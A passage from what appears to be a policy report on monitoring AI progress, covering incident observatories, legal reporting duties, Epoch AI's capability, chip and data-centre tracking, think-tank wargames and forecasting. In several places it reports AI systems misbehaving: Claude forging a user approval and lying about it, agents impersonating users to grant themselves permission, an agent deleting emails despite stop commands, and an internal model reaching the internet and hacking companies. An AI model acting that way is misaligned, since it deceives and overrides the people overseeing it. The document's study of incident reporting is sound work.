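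Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the model's scoring on 52 posts. The model's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the model scores posts much as an expert would, but not that the posts are genuine, since people can fake screenshots.

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, so incidents rose by a factor of about 2.9 relative to the amount of discussion. If people were also using AI agents three times as much, that would explain all of this relative rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate greater use from a higher rate of incidents, because they don't know how many conversations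 went normally.

Later figures show why a monitor needs the whole series. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The prototype had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, the July rise was a recovery after the count had fallen by roughly half by June.

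The Observatory is closer to a passive collector than its name suggests. It publishes a running count and searches for posts instead of waiting for submissions. But it doesn't test models, and a case enters its data only if a user notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it on X. Software developers posted most of this year's cases, though many others can't post because their employers' confidentiality rules forbid it. If the developers who do post moved to another site, the count would fall even if AI systems were behaving worse.

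### Reports to governments

Companies have better evidence than people posting on X do, and some laws now require companies to report it. Other channels let employees, customers and the public submit reports.

| Channel | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must; anyone may | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
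| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |
| EU serious-incident reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for the models | National authorities; the AI Office for the models | Nothing by default |
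| EU complaints tool | Any person or organisation, under their own name | None | AI Office, which may pass it to a national authority | Nothing by default |
| EU whistleblower tool | People who work with or for a provider, anonymously if they wish | None | AI Office | Nothing by default |
| EU channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on another company's model, under their own name | None | AI Office | Nothing by default |

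The legal deadlines are short compared with the other delays. At the current rate of progress, METR's time horizon grows by only about 10% in 15 days. However, the deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) quotes Tommy Shaffer Shane as saying that recent events showed companies don't necessarily monitor every setting where such behaviour can appear, especially when they use models internally. The public then has to wait for an annual summary, much of which will be out of date when it appears.

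The definitions in these laws also limit what companies must report. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that discovers an alarming new ability before anyone gets hurt may therefore have no incident to report. According to Arab 48, the Observatory wants the British government to make companies monitor and report serious incidents. Shaffer Shane wants companies to disclose minor incidents and near misses too.

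The EU's three reporting tools launched when the AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, so members of the public can't use it to report suspected breaches of those companies' safety duties. A business that builds on such a model can complain through a separate channel if it makes a reasoned case. Employees and contractors can use the whistleblower tool, which has a secure inbox where they can answer officials' questions anonymously.

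The whistleblower tool is the most promising of the three for early warning, because insiders may know about a model months before its release. But all three are for reporting suspected violations of the law, so an employee who sees a model gain a surprising ability has no obvious reason to use them if the company is following every rule.

People may also volunteer fewer reports when the recipient can penalise them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that systems rarely both help people learn from accidents and punish those responsible. American aviation partly addresses this with at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. A government that wants early warning should likewise separate its channel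 for reporting near misses from its enforcement office.

### What passive collection can catch

Collecting reports passively is cheap. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, says the AI Incident Database has run on a tight budget, although central banks and intergovernmental organisations rely on it. Passive collection also has broad coverage, because it can include companies that would never agree to an inspection. The Observatory scores 0 for its tie to developers, yet its examples include products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

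Passive collection is most useful for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for. In one incident in *Scheming in the wild*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website. When the user objected, Claude falsely claimed the message had come from the user. By August the Observatory was reporting several cases of AI systems imitating their users to give themselves permission. A security team that read the first case in the spring could have checked whether its own approval system had the same weakness.

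This worked because the behaviour was already happening in public. Passive collection can't warn of an ability before anyone uses it, and its records may appear long after the event. On 23 February 2026 an agent built with the software OpenClaw tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails while ignoring her commands to stop. The Observatory's data, which end on 12 March, almost certainly include this case. The AI Incident Database added it between May and July, at least nine weeks after the event, though it listed a bus crash in Japan within about a week.

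Passive collectors are therefore better suited to two of Langan Riekhof and Lin's categories, new uses and later effects, than to emergence or timing. Most of the reports they store have little to do with frontier AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) placed only 11 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July in its group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 for scams and impersonation.

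### Signs of failure and corrections for bias

A growing backlog is an early sign of trouble. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported that, two years after the AI Incident Database opened, submissions that didn't meet its entry rules had piled up in the review queue. The paper proposed new categories for them. A funder should ask for the size of the queue and the typical delay between an event and its record, because a collector can publish more entries every quarter while falling further behind.

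Another sign is that most entries still have only one source after several months, which means nobody is following them up. Single-source entries are unavoidable at first, and a rule against them would delay every warning, but the collector could mark them and contact the people who made the original reports. On X, it could give more weight to shared chat links, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider impossible to fake.

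A lack of reports from a large developer is harder to interpret. The company may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or read the legal definition narrowly. Officials can compare its filings with public reports about its products and ask for its monitoring records if the two conflict. Outsiders can't make that comparison in California, because the annual summary is anonymised. Careful companies have some reason to want fuller disclosure. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame careful companies for harm that the least responsible company caused.

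Raw incident counts need correcting before anyone treats them as a trend. Atherton warns that clusters in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what its editors chose to research. Reports of fake election videos in Kosovo led him to search local coverage for older cases, and Kosovo cases then made up a noticeable part of the summer's additions. It helps to record the date of each event separately from the date of entry, and to label the results of special searches so that analysts can leave them out.

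Incident counts based on press reports need adjusting for how much the press covers AI. The OECD charts incidents as a proportion of all AI news, and that proportion has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more coverage. This is better than a raw count, but the proportion would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' share prices. The number of hours that people use AI agents would be a better denominator, but only the developers can supply it.

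Comparing two overlapping databases can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. Suppose one database contains 300 incidents and another contains 60, with 20 appearing in both. The first contains a third of the second's incidents. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the true total is about 900. This estimate assumes that the databases collect incidents independently, but both tend to include the famous ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 900 is better treated as a minimum. Aviation shows how complete reporting can become. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American airlines and others report 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

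## Running an observatory on public data

An observatory collects data itself instead of waiting for reports. The figures it publishes over time are useful only if the measures stay fixed, new figures come out regularly and outsiders can repeat the method. If a measure changes between editions, a jump in the figures may come from the new method rather than a change in AI. Readers also can't tell a mistake from a real change if the method is secret.

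The most complete example for frontier AI is Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute founded in 2021. It publishes ongoing data series on models, chips and data centres, which anyone may reuse.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A series built on a single test ends when models start getting nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by merging many tests. The statistics come from school examinations, where item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index, a model's expected score on a test is

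expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI takes all the scores it has, with gaps wherever a model didn't take a test, and estimates the three quantities together.

The calculation gives a test a high difficulty if models that do well on other tests fail it, so nobody has to decide by hand which tests are hard. Some models take both an old test and its replacement, which puts the two on the same scale and means the series can continue after either test is dropped.

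The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This rate gives a rough idea of how long a test will stay useful. A model needs about 13 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on the ARC-AGI test, but about 35 on WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a gentler slope. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. A new observatory should mostly pick tests like WeirdML, and add a few steep ones to place the newest models precisely.

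Epoch AI reports that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's current figure of 3.6 months.

Recent models have scored above the trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, and at the usual rate the best score would have reached about 168 five months later. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about five months ahead of the trend. That lead deserves attention, but the 90% range for Claude Fable 5 alone was 159 to 166, which is wider than five months of usual progress.

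*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, includes a way to detect sudden accelerations, which might mean that AI is speeding up its own development. The method tests for a single date at which the trend steepens. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the same title that a real acceleration might be more gradual and need other methods. Any such test also needs several models released after the change to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good release.

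Published scores can also change. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores when new results come in, and GPT-5.5 Pro went from 159.4 in its spring analysis to 161.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about two months of progress. An observatory should therefore archive every version of its data, so that people can later establish what it knew when it gave a warning or failed to give one.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as with IQ, so equal gains in the index needn't be equal gains in ability. This is a good reason not to set an alarm at a bare number such as 180. Epoch AI accepts that the things people care about may not rise in step with the index. Developers can also tune models to particular tests or publish only flattering results. To counter this, Epoch AI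 runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

### Counting chips

Chip makers have to report their revenue to shareholders, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses those figures to estimate how many chips were sold. For Nvidia, the largest seller, researchers take the quarterly revenue from AI computing, split it among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and divide each type's revenue by its estimated price.

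They then check the result against anything the company discloses. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total was within 3% of Nvidia's, but only because its overestimate for Hopper partly offset a 15% underestimate for Blackwell.

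Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the institute is least sure about Amazon's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. A factor of two is about nine months of growth at the current rate.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* has other figures from 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter, twice as much computing power as in the second. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January.

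Company accounts lag behind shipments. Nvidia, for example, had begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. An observatory can look further up the supply chain for earlier signs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components estimates the supply of silicon wafers, advanced packaging and memory, and allows for the time between using a component and shipping the finished chip.

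### Measuring data centres from above

Chips need buildings, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. It looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much power the computers use, because they turn that power into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, then calculates

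IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook one kind of cooling for another and estimated the power of one building at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for its size. Where Epoch AI could check its estimates against another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had tuned the model using those comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of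 the true value.

Other trackers reach different results. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, and Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analysing the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

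Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites, most of them American, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts and the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30% to 79%).

Data centre construction gives much earlier warning than test scores do. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's database includes sites under construction, so observers can use it to look two to three years ahead. Plans are sometimes delayed, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

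This gives good warning of how much computing power developers will have. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A government that needs two years to expand its electricity grid or its testing staff can plan around that trend. But the images don't always show who will use a site, because AI companies rent computing power under agreements that are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to fill part of this gap by estimating the computing power available to five leading developers.

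### How soon anyone can download it

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. If such models reliably trail the best closed ones by some number of months, then each new closed model gives warning of what will soon be available to everyone.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest ECI score on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching up with. The gap in ECI score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points a year, so four months is a cautious figure for planning.

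How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026 and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. In August, AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably in part because developers of open models tune them more to the public tests.

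The lag between closed and open models is one of the most useful things an observatory without inside access can publish. If a closed model becomes able to break into company networks, software makers can expect criminals to have a similar model roughly half a year later. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

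### Research strength as an indirect sign

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, runs the Critical Technology Tracker, which covers 64 technologies over two decades and measures each country's share of the most highly cited 10% of publications. *Could've seen it coming*, published in ASPI's *The Strategist*, reports that Chinese institutions produced 36.5% of these publications in machine learning between 2019 and 2023, while American institutions produced 15.4%. In language processing, the two countries were almost level, at about 24% to 25%.

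These counts may help predict where a country will be strong in ten years, but they are little help in predicting the next model. Citations take years to build up. A country also needs chips, money and companies to turn research into products, and frontier developers can keep their best methods secret. China overtook the United States on the machine-learning measure in 2017, but American companies still make the strongest models. ASPI says the tracker made DeepSeek's advance foreseeable, but national shares of papers don't show which company will make an advance or when.

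### Slower and broader bodies

Several international and academic bodies cover much more than Epoch AI does, including laws, jobs and public opinion, but publish less often.

| Body | How often it publishes | What it covers | Age of the data on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | Every spring | Research, test scores, investment, policy, public opinion | Roughly 3 to 15 months, since most of it describes the previous calendar year |
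| OECD AI observatory | Continuously | National policies, incidents in the news | Days for news; longer for policies, which governments have to report |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with short updates; second edition in February 2026 | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | About 8 weeks for the newest evidence in the first edition |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yearly | Existing research on opportunities, risks and effects | The age of the studies it uses, plus drafting time |

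A report on AI can need updating before it comes out. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, was finished on 5 December 2024 and published on 29 January 2025. During those eight weeks, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were far better than earlier ones, so Bengio had to add a note at the front. Later in 2025, his team began issuing short updates between editions.

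The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025, with 40 members and a mandate to write summaries that inform policy without prescribing it. Neither the panel nor the Safety Report is likely to be the first to report a capability change, since both mainly assess other people's research. But they can give governments an agreed set of facts, so that when a faster body raises an alarm, officials don't first have to argue about whether AI can do such things at all.

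### The Global AI Observatory proposal

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, in *The world needs a global AI observatory*, proposed a single world body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Member organisations would nominate the experts, scientists would do most of the work, and governments would decide what to do with it. A longer version by Mulgan and Siddarth gives the observatory six functions:

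- a standard worldwide database of incidents;
- a register of the AI systems with the largest effects, ideally with rules for outside access to models;
- shared data on spending, locations and uses;
- working groups on effects in fields such as employment and health;
- policy options and model laws for governments;
- an annual report with predictions about technologies likely to arrive in the next few years.

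The shorter version leaves out the model laws, which better fits the promise to focus on facts. A body that drafts laws would also find it harder to win the support of both the United States and China, which Mulgan and colleagues consider necessary.

Mulgan and Siddarth accept that the observatory would have to work far faster than the IPCC, whose full assessments take five to seven years. Even an annual report is too slow when METR's time horizon grows tenfold in a year. The incident database and the shared data could be updated continuously, and they are the parts worth keeping for early warning. Other bodies have since taken on much of the proposed work. The OECD collects incidents worldwide, and the UN panel writes the yearly summary.

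Nobody has built the global register, which could collect evidence that isn't public. Mulgan and colleagues would choose which systems to include by the number of people affected, the hours of use and the stakes. A model that a few hundred engineers use to automate AI research would score low on the first two, although it may be the one governments most need to know about. To give early warning, the register should include unreleased models above some level of ability, however few people use them.

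### What public data miss

A monitor that counts only chips and buildings can miss changes in training methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The best ECI scores had been rising by 6 points a year for models without such training, and rose by 14 points a year for models with it. Over roughly the same period, growth in new computing power slowed from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. A monitor that followed only chips could therefore have forecast a slowdown just as the pace of progress more than doubled. Test scores revealed the change only after the models were released.

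Unreleased models don't appear in public data. Epoch AI normally needs at least four informative test scores to place a model on its index. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outsiders couldn't evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 because the company hadn't released it publicly. Even released models can be hard to measure. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5, safeguards redirected about 8% of the tasks to an older model, so Fable 5's score partly reflected the older model's ability.

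Companies can apply the same methods to better data. *Epoch AI*, an online digest of Anthropic's documentation, describes how the company adapted the ECI software and added hundreds of tests, mostly internal. Anthropic can therefore detect a change in its own capability trend before Epoch AI has any public scores. The digest also reports that Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, so even the leading public observatory sometimes works as a contracted analyst. An observatory that accepts such access should label those results separately, because they depend on a company's permission, which it may withdraw.

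### Money and independence

Epoch AI gives its data away but also sells custom research and advice, and it advertises on its website that leaders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind trust it. Its most serious dispute over independence concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that it introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

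Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch. He admitted Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set, unseen by OpenAI, to check the company's results.

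A verbal promise is weak protection, and the first independent result did little to reassure people. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems to get its own higher score, and no evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the answers. More recent scores are reassuring, because whatever advantage OpenAI got from its access wasn't enough to keep it in the lead. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Anthropic's model on the hardest problems and about 75% for OpenAI's.

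The late disclosure still damaged trust in a kind of measurement that outsiders can't repeat. Anyone can recalculate Epoch AI's chip estimates from company accounts, but the questions in a private test have to stay secret. An observatory that runs such a test should name its funders when it announces the test and refuse any contract that forbids this. It could also have another organisation that takes no money from developers hold some of the questions and run them on each new model.

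## Using think tanks to interpret and forecast

Think tanks take other people's measurements of AI, argue about what will follow from them, and bring their arguments to people in government. They work on questions that can't be answered from the measurements alone, such as whether an official who learns that the best model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index should hire more cyber defenders.

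Think tanks reach officials in several ways. Their experts testify to legislators. At a Senate hearing, Jim Mitre of RAND warned that advanced AI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (Washington Times, 2025). People also move between government and think tanks. Before joining RAND, Mitre helped the Pentagon establish its Chief Digital and AI Office, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). Governments also commission studies or take part in them. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister.

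On the scale given earlier, a hearing or an occasional briefing scores 1 for the tie to decision-makers. A study for a named official who is waiting for the answer scores closer to 2, and is the arrangement Whittlestone and Clark wanted.

### A report on automated AI research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The letter gave little evidence. By August the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had published a report that split the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that preparing the option to pace it is a good response.

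For the first claim, the report used METR's time horizon, a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and several of Anthropic's findings. In one project on an open AI safety problem, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. The evidence was mixed on whether automation was already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

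The Institute for Progress concluded that the claim of rapid progress towards full automation has empirical support, but that the risks of full automation and its effect on the pace of AI progress are less well understood. It said that claims about both rest more on qualitative arguments, and that it couldn't rule them out.

That was a fair reading in August, but four of the results came from Anthropic, which sells the models. The report itself says that judging such claims takes more than open letters and companies' private studies. It was also soon outdated. By November, Epoch AI's index and METR's assessment of Anthropic both pointed to faster progress. The report's doubling time for the time horizon, roughly seven months, was about twice METR's November figure.

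Much of the information the Institute for Progress wanted was available only inside the companies, including how well internal models handle long, messy tasks, how far they are ahead of public ones, how often staff check the AI's work, and how companies divide computing power between training, experiments and customers. Outsiders also know little about how much models gain from more training on problems with checkable answers, although such training has driven much of the recent progress. American law requires companies to disclose almost none of this publicly. According to the report, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have made OpenAI disclose that one of its internal models had reached the internet and hacked other companies.

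Two of the report's 23 recommendations concern transparency. The first is that companies should voluntarily publish these figures, as they used to. For example, OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020. The Institute for Progress argues that rivals already know most of the industry-wide figures, so publishing them would do little commercial harm. The second is that Congress should require companies to disclose incidents, the documents that set out how a model should behave, and how they manage the risks of automated research. It also includes better protection for whistleblowers.

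The figures most useful for early warning would therefore stay optional. If publishing them burdens companies so little, it is hard to see why they stopped. OpenAI itself has asked for a legal duty to report such indicators, which is more than the think tank wants.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, could fill part of the gap, and the Institute for Progress thinks it would work. The bill would require companies to report when an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Companies would then have to report a capability change before anyone got hurt, which SB 53 mostly doesn't require. But the word "unprompted" could greatly weaken the rule, because a company whose staff instruct a model to automate their research might argue that it has nothing to report.

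The report also usefully clarifies "pacing", which the letter left vague. It proposes thresholds for particular kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards safety research or spreading existing AI more widely. A monitor could watch for companies crossing these thresholds, but under the proposal the US government's AI testing centre would set them.

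*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, is less specific about what to measure and pays more attention to what happens after a warning. It recommends writing contingency plans for particular scenarios, holding regular exercises with companies, and reviewing each incident afterwards, so that the US government can notice new AI capabilities, change policy quickly and contain incidents. A ministry could use these recommendations to prepare for receiving information from a monitor, which could use the Institute for Progress's list to decide what to collect.

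CNAS also expected voluntary information-sharing to become less adequate as companies had more to lose from transparency, so it wants officials to plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case the voluntary approach fails. But the recommendation doesn't define failure, so officials could postpone the decision indefinitely. Neither think tank attaches a probability or a date to its main conclusions, so it will be hard to tell later whether the conclusions were right.

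### Rehearsing a crisis

Think tanks also run exercises in which people act out a crisis. RAND's method, "The Day After", dates to studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers ran one exercise six times between January and June 1995, changing it as they learned. In the AI version, which usually takes two hours, players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in an emergency.

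*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from Faster, Please!, summarises six 2025 runs of a scenario called Cyber Surprise. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some runs, former senior national-security officials. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as the flaws they relied on disappear. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, and Taiwan's systems fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China, but an AI outside its operators' control or a third party could also be responsible.

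Many players wanted to escalate by sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access before it vanished, and some suggested stealing the model. They also felt they were deciding without key information, such as how capable LING MAO was and how far comparable American models had progressed. Players repeatedly asked for advance plans to protect infrastructure and work with allies.

The escalation is worrying, but the scenario encouraged it. A story that opens with American access disappearing is likely to make players want to use that access while they can. Six runs of the same story also can't show how officials would react to a different one.

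RAND invented LING MAO, so the exercise gives no warning about China. Girven, writing for RAND about the exercises, says "The goal is not prediction but preparedness". By his count, the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, but repeating a scenario doesn't make it more likely to happen.

Exercises can still improve a monitor's list of indicators. In Cyber Surprise, the first sign is that one country's networks suddenly get patched much faster, and a real agency could watch for that. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise by CSIS, another Washington think tank, an AI agent played China. While the American side defended its many targets, the agent switched from disrupting military logistics to corrupting the data that planners relied on. A monitor that counted only network failures would miss such an attack.

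Who plays also matters, because former officials may know how government works but serving officials will have to respond. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that members and staff of two congressional committees took part in the CSIS exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed these sessions with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila.

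### How accurate the forecasts have been

Organised forecasting means asking many people for probabilities, then checking their answers against events. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of prediction. In 2022 it ran a tournament with 169 participants. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened.

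Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, to the results that AI achieved on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had considered 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology. However, the four AI results all come from the same burst of progress, so underestimating them is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

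The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but neither beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions about the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Subject | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
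| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
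| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. The misses on cyber and weapons matter most for early warning, because governments most need time to prepare for those abilities.

Long-range forecasts can soon look wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are among the most famous problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was produced in November 2026. Spread evenly over 15 years, the experts' forecast implies a chance of about 6% a year. They weren't strictly wrong,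 since they thought success by 2040 more likely than not, but a government that relied on their forecast would probably not have prepared for a proof in 2026.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the same panel's views from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' forecasts therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

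The panel also predicted the length of the longest task that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, using METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The experts' median therefore matches the old trend, whether or not they got it by extending that trend. Doubling every 3.6 months from the same starting point would lead to about 7.6 hours by the end of the year. Extending a trend works well until the trend changes, and an early-warning body exists largely to notice such changes.

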